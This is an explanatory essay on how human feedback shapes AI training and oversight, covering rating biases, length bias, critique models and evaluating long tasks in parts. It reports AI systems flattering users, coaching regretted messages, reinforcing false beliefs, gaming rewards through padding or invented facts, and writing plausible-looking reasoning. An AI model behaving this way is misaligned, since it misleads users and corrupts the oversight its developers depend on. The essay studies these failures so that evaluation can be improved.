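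The evidence therefore doesn't establish that thumbs-up buttons caused the problem. OpenAI didn't give the weight of the new reward or describe a version of the update trained without it. According to the first post, the company already used thumbs ratings to train its models, and it is unclear from either account how the new use differed. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the extra reward would have provided much better evidence.

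The tests before release had a related weakness. If immediate ratings favour flattery during training, similar ratings are unlikely to expose it in a test. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

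Timing may explain part of this case, although the consequences appeared quickly. Compliments that are pleasant at first can become irritating with repetition, but a rating of a single answer records only the first reaction. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later that year, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". This aim is sensible, but it doesn't specify when users would be asked or what they would know by then.

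### When users click

Users choose when to click, which adds a further bias. Meta runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained models to predict users' reactions to these characters, including whether a user would give a thumbs-up. The predictions broadly matched trained annotators' judgements, but the team still decided that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward.

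Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the answer that followed. The predictor therefore scored long answers above questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible. People also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them a good night, and the predictor learned to give flattery high scores. Nie and colleagues link this to the problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

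Meta now uses predicted thumbs-ups only as an additional score when selecting example answers for training. It also watches for rewards that rise too quickly, after one version won 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model while real engagement fell. These precautions protect Meta's measures of engagement, such as how much people use the characters, but those measures don't show whether the conversations are good for users.

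### Regret and lasting approval

Asking for ratings later helps when people would withdraw their approval once they knew the facts, but not when they know the facts and still like being flattered. If a compliment adds 0.3 to a reply's rating today and the user enjoys it just as much next month, it also adds 0.3 to a rating given then.

Both kinds of approval may help explain why users tended to favour potentially harmful conversations when rating Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups more often than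 average.

Some of this approval didn't last. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives. Many of the users soon regretted sending them, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". Ratings collected after the messages were sent would have reflected this regret.

In about 50 other cases, users adopted elaborate false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and many acted on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most continued to believe. Asking these users later wouldn't have corrected the factual error behind their approval, because they interpreted what happened through the same belief. Correcting it would require an evaluator with independent evidence. The two counts don't show which pattern is more common, since the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

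Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the high ratings may reflect a robust wish to defer to the chatbot. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and someone who knowingly asks for a ready-made message may be happy with the result. If users still approve after seeing reliable evidence of how the advice turned out, their approval is a preference. A developer who doesn't want to train for that preference needs a standard other than user satisfaction, such as OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. Measuring long-term satisfaction wouldn't solve the problem, because a user who never tires of flattery would stay satisfied.

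## One click for several qualities, and richer ways to answer

Evaluators who see everything relevant and have time to think may still be unable to fully record their opinion. Suppose someone asks two chatbots how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One gives the right number of days in a single sentence, while the other writes a page of well-organised advice but gets the number wrong. A careful reader notices this, but the interface only lets them click on the better answer. The click doesn't record why they preferred it, by how much, or which sentence was wrong.

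A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, however long the evaluator spent on it. A finer scale, such as Anthropic's eight-point one, can record how much better an answer is, but not why. The choice is also relative, so, as Lambert notes, the data will mark one answer as chosen even if both are wrong.

### Correctness and length in a single number

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators check both answers. Being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's log-odds of winning (its lead in the Bradley-Terry formula), and every extra 100 words adds 0.5. If both answers are the same length, the correct one wins 73% of the time. But a wrong answer that is 300 words longer has a net lead of 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so evaluators still choose it 62% of the time.

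A developer who sees only the 62% can't tell what the evaluators care about, because evaluators who ignored correctness and valued each extra 100 words at 0.17 would produce the same figure.

Other pairs can separate the two effects. When two correct answers differ by 300 words, for example, the longer one wins 82% of the time, and only length can explain that. This works as long as length and correctness vary separately. But if the correct answer in every training pair is also 200 words longer, it leads by 2.0 and wins 88% of the time. A reward model can reproduce that win rate exactly by giving 1.0 for every 100 words and nothing for correctness, and it may well learn something close to this, because length is much easier to detect. A wrong answer 300 words longer than a correct one would then lead by 3.0 and win 95% of comparisons, even though evaluators chose the correct answer in most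 training pairs.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that comparisons can reinforce a bias that correlates with quality, because each comparison records which answer is better but not why. Wang and colleagues call traits such as length "survivor features" because they survive when many human aims are compressed into one score.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three preference datasets. Only WebGPT, which covers long answers to general questions, consisted of direct human comparisons. One of the others used upvotes on technical questions, and the third used preferences generated by a language model. On WebGPT, training increased the average length of an answer from 100 tokens to 230.

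To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, which suggests that length accounted for 98% of the gain. This figure is somewhat unreliable, because the trained answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share due to length was 85%. It was 73% on the generated preferences and 47% on the upvotes, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

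Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated evaluators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The evaluators seem to have responded to more than length. Answers from the length-only training averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as those from ordinary RLHF, and picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model didn't help, winning only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to add detail. The simulated evaluators were language models, which may have their own preference for length.

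The people who compared answers for the WebGPT dataset only slightly preferred longer ones. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of their choices. But the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most of the training pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer answer. It predicted only 61.5% of human choices correctly.

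### Do people prefer longer answers?

Some more recent data favours long answers only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined preferences in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. The small gap is reassuring about the evaluators, but reward models can still turn a slight tendency into a strong one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of people and reward models on the same answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The reward models disagreed with this majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a weak negative correlation with people's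 choices (−0.12) but a positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). People were, if anything, put off by the features that the reward model tended to favour. Much of the problem here is therefore that reward models incorrectly model the reasons behind human choices.

Lists are different because people preferred them too. The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, so people must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of pairs or more. In a sample of the reward models' training data, evaluators also chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. This preference may not be a bias, since a list can make an answer easier to use. It would be a bias if evaluators took the tidy layout as a sign of careful research, but we can't tell from a click which of these happened.

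Newer reward models don't all give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems, because a solution can become much longer and stay correct. An older model scored the wordy versions higher, while newer ones sometimes overcorrected and scored them lower. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type to the features that can affect a reward model's scores.

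*BiasReducer* (2026) collected votes in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These votes are a useful test because a reward model that simply rewards length and formatting will get them wrong.

### How comparison sites correct for style

Websites that rank chatbots by public vote face the same problem, because a chatbot can rise in the ranking by writing longer answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that LMSYS (2024) first published in August 2024, correct for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the formula becomes

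$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of their answers in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists. The software estimates all of these numbers together from the votes, then ranks the chatbots by $\beta$. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative. An extra 20 tokens count for 0.33 if the shorter answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if it has 500.

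Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. The three authors caution that the analysis uses only votes people happened to cast. If a chatbot explains its reasoning, its answers may become both longer and better, and the correction will then wrongly attribute some of the improvement to length. They hoped to run randomised trials to settle this.

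Other sites correct for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjustments for length, formatting and loading time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site, formerly Chatbot Arena, found two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, which it inserts into ordinary conversations. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. A site can only add a term for a bias it has noticed, and none of these terms measures whether a voter read both answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, warns that some users may not read the answers carefully and that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

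Companies have good reason to look for whatever the corrections miss. In an April 2025 statement, Arena's operators complained that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 "customized … to optimize for human preference" without making this clear (quoted in Willison, 2025). They didn't explain in the statement what Meta had changed, so style may have been only part of it.

### Separate ratings

Evaluators can remove much of the confusion by rating correctness and length separately. In the earlier illustration, an evaluator who has checked the long answer will rate it as wrong even if they like its length. The developer can then decide how much each quality should count. If correctness has a weight of 3.0 instead of 1.0, the wrong answer with 300 extra words scores 1.5 below the correct one instead of 0.5 above it. But the wrong answer still catches up at 600 extra words instead of 200, and a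 language model can easily write that many. It is safer to stop rewarding length beyond a certain point or to leave length out of the reward.

Separate ratings don't help when evaluators can't check correctness. They will probably still rate it, based on how knowledgeable the answer looks. If length impresses them as much as before and they have nothing else to go on, they will rate the wrong answer with 300 extra words as more correct 82% of the time. They would make the same mistake in a single overall verdict, but separate ratings label it "correctness", so a developer who gives that rating extra weight will reward length even more. Evaluators need a "can't tell" option and some reason to use it.

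### Marked passages

Evaluators can also mark the part of an answer that is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this with a model that answered questions from supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. The team trained a separate reward model for each of these three categories. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a relevance score for each part of a sentence, a factual score for each sentence and a completeness score for the whole answer. For comparison, the same workers judged pairs of answers in the usual way, and the team trained another model on their choices.

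In human checks of answers to 200 test questions, the new method made fewer factual errors than ordinary RLHF and produced less irrelevant or repetitive text. It also won 19.5% of comparisons for completeness and lost 9.5%, with the rest tied. Overall preferences were closer, with people preferring the new method's answer in 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF's in 24.5%. With 200 questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost 30% of the time. Still, ordinary RLHF showed no advantage in overall preference, even though it had been trained on that kind of judgment.

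Knowing where an error is seems to help on its own. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used an automatic detector of toxic language as the reward. When they rewarded the change in the detector's score after each sentence instead of scoring only the finished text, the trained model's measured toxicity was 0.081 rather than 0.130. The experiment used no human evaluators and measured the result with the same detector, so it shows that locating errors is useful but didn't test whether people can locate them.

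Two workers marked the errors in each of 300 answers, and they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or part of a sentence contained one, so the rewards use those units. Workers also agreed more about each category of error than about which of two answers was better. The reward model for completeness predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, against 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences. Because the two models predicted different judgments, the gap suggests that completeness is easier to judge than overall quality, but it is weak evidence of which model would be more useful.

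The paper argues that this detail costs nothing extra, because both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid \$1.65. But in that time, a worker either compared four answers or marked and corrected only one.

Separate rewards also give the model new ways to exploit them. Removing the relevance reward raised the average answer length from 102 to 179 tokens, because the model copied large parts of the passages to make its answers more complete. Without the factual reward, the model answered more directly and invented facts. The model could easily exploit each reward in a way that another reward discouraged. Someone also has to choose the weights, which affect answer length. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from 75 to 110 tokens.

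Lambert lists marked passages and written feedback among the less explored methods, since they complicate data collection. Separate judgements of whole answers have continued in other forms. Lambert names Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), which adds comparisons to ratings. Rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, apply a similar idea to more kinds of tasks.

Rubrics can bring back the bias towards long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that require something to be present. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, while criteria about what to leave out showed no such link with length. This resembles what happened when Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias can push the agent towards another,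 so a developer who penalises length may, for example, get more confident or flattering answers instead.

### Corrections and demonstrations

Corrections are a particularly good way to show which quality matters. If an evaluator fixes a wrong date in a 400-word answer, the old and new versions have the same length, tone and layout, so the new one must be better because of the date. But evaluators only fix errors they notice, so software that treats the corrected version as ideal will also learn to reward the errors that remain.

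Behaviour that nobody corrected is also hard to interpret. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents that uses signals from real sessions, such as retries and users' disapproval, rather than votes alone. Until the end of September, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Models could therefore earn credit only after making mistakes, and more mistakes gave them more chances to earn it. Arena now counts every turn that it can judge. The old score was used only for ranking, but an agent trained on it could have gained by making mistakes that were easy to fix.

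With a demonstration, the person produces the behaviour instead of judging the agent's. Someone who guides a robot's hand to a ball until the fingers close around it has shown a real grasp, whatever the camera angle. But demonstrations take longer. For the kind of task Wu and colleagues studied, writing an answer takes about 15 minutes, while marking or comparing answers takes six. They found that a model trained on human-written answers to all the training questions was still less factual and complete than one trained on marked errors. People also have to be able to do the task, and few could steer a simulated hopping robot through a backflip, though most would recognise one.

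### Written comments

A comment such as "the date is wrong, but I like the layout" gives the reason directly, but it is hard to turn into a reward. Wu and colleagues mention earlier methods in which one model revises an answer in response to a comment, and a reward model then picks the best revisions for training. If that reward model favours long answers, the bias returns when it picks the revisions, even if the commenter asked for a shorter answer.

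People's explanations aren't always reliable either. In the swapped-answer experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, participants often justified a choice they hadn't made. Written comments also take more effort than a click, so users who write them may not be typical. Comments are probably most useful for discovering what evaluators care about, which developers can then measure with simpler questions.

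### One formula for many kinds of feedback

A developer who collects several kinds of feedback needs some way to combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating each one as a choice from a set of options. People usually choose options that lead to high reward, so their choice is evidence about what they value:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

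$C$ is the set of options and $c$ is the one the person chose. The grounding $\psi(c)$ translates this option into behaviour, and $r$ is the reward for that behaviour. $\beta$ describes how reliably people pick the best option, and when $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the chatbot strengths in Arena's formula.)

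| Feedback | Options the person could have chosen | What the software infers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on the screen | The chosen behaviour is probably better |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up or down | The behaviour was better or worse than the person expected |
| Marked passage | Every passage of the same length | The marked passage is probably the best one |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | This change probably improves the behaviour most |
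| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The demonstrated behaviour is probably among the best |
| Instruction in words | Everything the person could have asked for | Behaviour that fits the instruction is probably better |

The options a person rejected can be as informative as the one they chose. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would presumably have asked for that, so the robot can infer that it should carry on and avoid the water. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, they probably thought a correction wouldn't be enough.

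This reasoning fails if the software is wrong about which options the person considered. Suppose a person shows a delivery robot the long way through a building because they don't know about a shortcut. Software that assumes they considered the shortcut will infer that they dislike it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person can produce a worse reward than a handwritten one.

The formula can also help decide which kind of feedback to request. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the software had little data about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments.

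The software combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that their errors are independent given the true reward. Suppose an evaluator is four times as likely to prefer a false grasp as a near miss, and four times as likely to give it the higher rating. Multiplying gives odds of 16 to 1. But if both judgements come from the same misleading video, the rating adds hardly any evidence, yet multiplying still raises the software's confidence in the mistake.

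Jeon and colleagues treat each option in a comparison as the behaviour that actually occurred, so they too leave out what the evaluator saw. But their formula lets an option stand for several possible behaviours, each with a probability. If those probabilities were the evaluator's beliefs about what happened, the average reward would be the apparent return that Lang and colleagues use for the software agent. The developer would still need to find out what the evaluator believed, and the evaluator's ratings, marks and comments would all depend on those same beliefs.

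## Judging a long task in parts

In decomposed evaluation, people judge the parts of a task that is too large to judge at once. A summary of a novel, for example, takes a minute or two to read, but only someone who knows the novel can tell whether the summary is good. OpenAI's evaluators needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid reading the whole book. The researchers split each book into short passages, and people judged summaries of the passages, then summaries of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book.

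The project used GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can process a whole novel at once, but evaluators still need as much time to read one as they did in 2021.

### From 200 passages to one summary

A fixed program cut each book, usually a novel of over 100,000 words, into passages. One model then wrote the summaries at every level.

| Level | What the model summarised | Summaries per book | Maximum length |
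|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| Section | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Larger section | Up to 8 section summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | The remaining summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The number of larger sections is an estimate from the other figures. The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide context from earlier in the story.

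The model first learned from summaries that people had written, then from the usual RLHF loop, in which people compared two summaries of the same text. Each summary was rewarded separately, so if a passage summary left out a vital clue, its reward didn't drop when the summary of the whole book came out wrong.

Evaluators at the lowest level spent about two and a half minutes reading the passage and then about a minute and a half on each comparison. At higher levels they read only the summaries that the model had worked from. For a whole book, these could be three summaries totaling fewer than 900 words. Wu and colleagues told evaluators to judge each summary against this input, not the book, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary counted as good. They would have liked evaluators to consult the original text when the input was confusing or contradictory, but this would have complicated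 the software and made the job harder, and the extra text wouldn't have fit in GPT-3's input.

Judging a book summary in parts saves time because people judge only a sample of the parts and the reward model learns to judge the rest. Judging every part would save no time, since comparing summaries of all 200 passages in a book would take about 13 hours, roughly as long as reading the book and writing a summary of it. Even a model trained only on the opening section of each book summarised whole books about as well as one trained on tasks from all levels.

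### Ratings from people who had read the books

The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average human summary, but the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones on average. The model's ratings were also well below those given to summaries at the separate levels, so judging the parts overstated the quality of the whole.

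Evaluators complained most often that the model confused characters. In the novel *In an Instant*, the narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one summary, which scored 2, the crash instead kills Finn's friend Mo, who then notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. The model probably confused them because first-person passages seldom name their narrator, so it had to guess who was speaking.

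Many summaries read like lists of events, and some left out the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model also added details it had learned from other books. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Evaluators who read only the lower summaries cannot tell whether such a detail came from the book.

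More training at the higher levels should have made the summaries more coherent, but the last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this. One possible cause is that evaluators agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

### When good parts make a good whole

Decomposed evaluation works if people can judge each part on its own, if they can see the errors in a part, and if someone also judges how the parts fit together. Novels often don't meet the first condition. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. An evaluator who saw only the passage could easily have agreed.

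Evaluators who each judge one part of a task can miss problems in how the parts fit together. For example, an assistant might book a flight that lands at 18:00 and a train that leaves from the other side of the city at 18:20. Each booking has the right date and a good price, so two evaluators who each check one of them will approve, but anyone who sees both times will notice that the connection is too short.

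But judging the combination only helps if the parts include the relevant information. Suppose the treasurer of a village choir steals £50 in each of a novel's 40 chapters. Every chapter contains bigger events, so every chapter summary rightly leaves out the theft. The evaluator of the final summary sees only these 40 accurate summaries and approves a final summary that omits the £2,000 theft the book is about, even though every evaluator has judged correctly. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with love or resentment that builds up through small details.

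A summary tree also makes some errors easy to trace. Someone who doubts a claim in the final summary can follow it down through the levels to the original passage. This doesn't work for omissions, because nothing in the final summary would prompt anyone to look for them.

Asking a specific question at every level can preserve details that a general summary would drop. In a small test, the team added a question about the book to the instructions at each level. They judged that the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. A reader who asked "does anyone steal anything?" might well find out about the treasurer, but someone has to think of the question, and the model has to process the whole book again for each one.

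Another option is to divide the judgement among specialists instead of dividing the work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses the fact that experts who don't know the right answer can often rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has five options, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, the experts will rule out its answer in a quarter of those cases, or 5% of the total. Multiplying that 5% by four gives the error rate, even though nobody has identified a right answer. This estimate is an average over many questions, so it is little help in judging any particular answer. It will also be too low if experts tend not to rule out the tempting wrong answers that the model gives.

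### How small errors add up

If evaluators have a probability $p$ of missing an error in each of $n$ parts, and the misses are independent, the probability that they miss at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If evaluators have a 1% chance of missing an error in each of 100 parts, the chance that they miss at least one is 63%. With 200 parts, as in a typical book, it is 87%. To bring it down to 5% for 100 parts, they could miss an error in no more than about one part in 2,000.

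The misses may not be independent. At the extreme, a single cause could make evaluators miss an error either in every part or in none. A book would then have only a 1% chance of containing any missed errors, but if it had any, it would have 100. The average would still be one per book, the same as with independent misses. Shared causes make an individual book more likely to be free of errors, but they also produce a consistent mistake that training can reinforce.

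Most missed errors in a passage never reach the final summary, since each level drops most of the detail. If one in ten survived, the 63% would fall to about 10%. But some errors make an event seem more important than it was, which makes them more likely to survive. If a dance is misreported as a marriage proposal, it is much more likely to remain after three rounds of summarising. Summarising at the higher levels can also introduce new errors.

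One way to look for such errors is to cut the book in different places. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries between passages changed the final summaries considerably. If the proposal disappears from the summary when the passage is a page longer, someone should check whether the proposal is real. This test would also miss the choir treasurer, because every reasonable way of cutting the book leaves out the £50.

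### Feedback on each step of an argument

Evaluators can also judge each step in a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, about 40% of its solutions contain a mistake. Judging each step shows where the mistake is, unlike judging only the final answer, but it can take ten judgements instead of one.

Judging a task in parts can also expose bad reasoning behind a right answer, such as two sign errors that cancel out. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and an invented argument may earn the same score when training rewards only the final answer. Such training can reward models for guessing the answer and then making up the working.

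Judging a task in parts works much better for mathematical proofs than for novels. A proof is correct if every step follows from the earlier ones and the last line is what the problem asked for. But someone who judges a ten-step plan one step at a time may approve each step because it has a 90% chance of working, even though the whole plan has only a 35% chance if the risks are independent.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue that judging a model's steps could be worthwhile even where training on results currently works better. They call this argument highly speculative. The results of long tasks are often slow or expensive to observe, so they expect developers to be tempted by a convenient substitute. An immediate rating, for example, is easier to collect than finding out whether the television was any good. However, the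 steps a model writes down may not be how it reached the answer, and if evaluators reward steps for looking sensible, the model may only learn to make them look that way.

### Written critiques

Checking a claimed mistake is often easier than finding one, so a second model can help by pointing out possible flaws. Saunders and colleagues tested this with short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Evaluators had no time limit and listed everything they found wrong with a summary. Half the time they worked alone, and half the time they also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model.

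Evaluators found about 50% more flaws with help. They criticised 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and 78% when they had help. To check whether the extra criticisms were right, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help.

The people who had planted the flaws also checked the other criticisms, and judged 73% valid when evaluators worked alone and 71% when they had help. Because assisted evaluators made more criticisms, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. All of these summaries had a real flaw, so the test can't show how often a false criticism would turn people against a good summary.

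The help made less difference when evaluators had to choose between two answers, as they usually do in RLHF. In an early experiment, the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Criticisms written by humans made a single evaluator's choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's criticisms was too small to distinguish from noise.

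### Critiques of code and false alarms

OpenAI later applied the idea to programs written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that quotes lines of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into a program and described them, then rated critiques of the program, so they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

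CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. People had already noticed all of these mistakes, so the test set contained none of the natural errors that people miss.

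In a further test that came closer to those, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. Some of this difference arises because the rechecked answers were ones CriticGPT had flagged, so the critiques themselves may have had less effect on the ratings than the difference implies. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was either wrong or too minor to matter much.

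A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial or invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems, but they don't know which setting would produce the best training data. They describe the rate of false and trivial complaints as still quite high.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. Evaluators working alone catch 40 of the bad programs and never reject a good one, so they make 60 mistakes. A critic then flags 80 of the bad programs and 180 of the 900 good ones. Evaluators who believed every report would miss 20 bad programs and reject 180 good ones, for a total of 200 mistakes. Even if evaluators accept every correct report, they have to dismiss at least 78% of the false alarms to make fewer mistakes than they would alone.

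Contractors who could edit CriticGPT's draft critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own and caught a similar number of real ones. They were more thorough than critiques by contractors working alone, but contained more false complaints.

The programs in these tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. A comment on one quoted passage is poorly suited to describing such a bug.

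### People checking an AI that is usually right

Evaluators may check a critic less carefully once they have learned to trust it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies with human judges, describes how hard it is to help people who can see the output of an AI they know is usually right. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The help may still have been useful, because the pair can do worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone. For developers who want human judgements, the relevant comparison is with unassisted people.

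People also find it hard to stick to checking. In the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded exams. Most began by grading every exam themselves, which would save no time. Some then proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as unusual answers or exams with zero or full marks. This is quicker but would miss errors in exams that look ordinary.

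*DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for reviewing documents, requires people to give their own verdict before they see the AI's. This also takes time, but the first verdict can't depend on the AI. The same order would work well for critiques. If evaluators judged an answer before and after reading a critique, developers could see how often critiques changed people's minds, and could plant errors in the answers to check whether the changes were improvements.

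*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives reviewers a checklist of ways in which an AI's critique can fail, including complaints about errors that aren't in the manuscript. Its feasibility study had only four newly recruited human supervisors, so it is better suited to testing whether the procedure is practical than to measuring how many false complaints it catches.

### Can a critic see what its trainers missed?

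A critic that learns from human approval may have the same blind spots as the people who approved it. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their critic learned from the same pool of evaluators it was meant to help, and is unlikely to write a criticism that none of them would have written. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

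A critic is useful only to the extent that it catches errors people would miss. If people miss 10% of errors and the critic catches 80% of those, 2% remain. If it catches only 10% of them, 9% remain, however well it does on errors people would have found anyway. As a rough measure, people working alone missed 73% of the planted flaws and people with the critic's help missed 55%, so the critic revealed about a quarter of what they would have missed. This suggests that the critic and people missed many of the same flaws, but not all.

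One reply to the objection is that people can confirm flaws they couldn't have found. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered. People labelling code as safe or unsafe would never mark it, so a model that copied their labels would learn to ignore it. But a critic model that learns which criticisms people can confirm might point to the hole, which a programmer could then test. This argument is good for code but much weaker for questions such as how to deal with climate change, where checking one criticism may require answering several equally difficult economic questions.

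The critic also has to be able to explain the flaw. Saunders and colleagues had models choose the better of two summaries, either directly or from written criticisms that people had checked. The direct choices were better, and larger models didn't narrow the gap. This suggests the models detected problems they didn't put into words, though they may also have used irrelevant clues, such as which evaluator's writing style a summary resembled. On some simpler tasks, including addition, the criticisms worked better.

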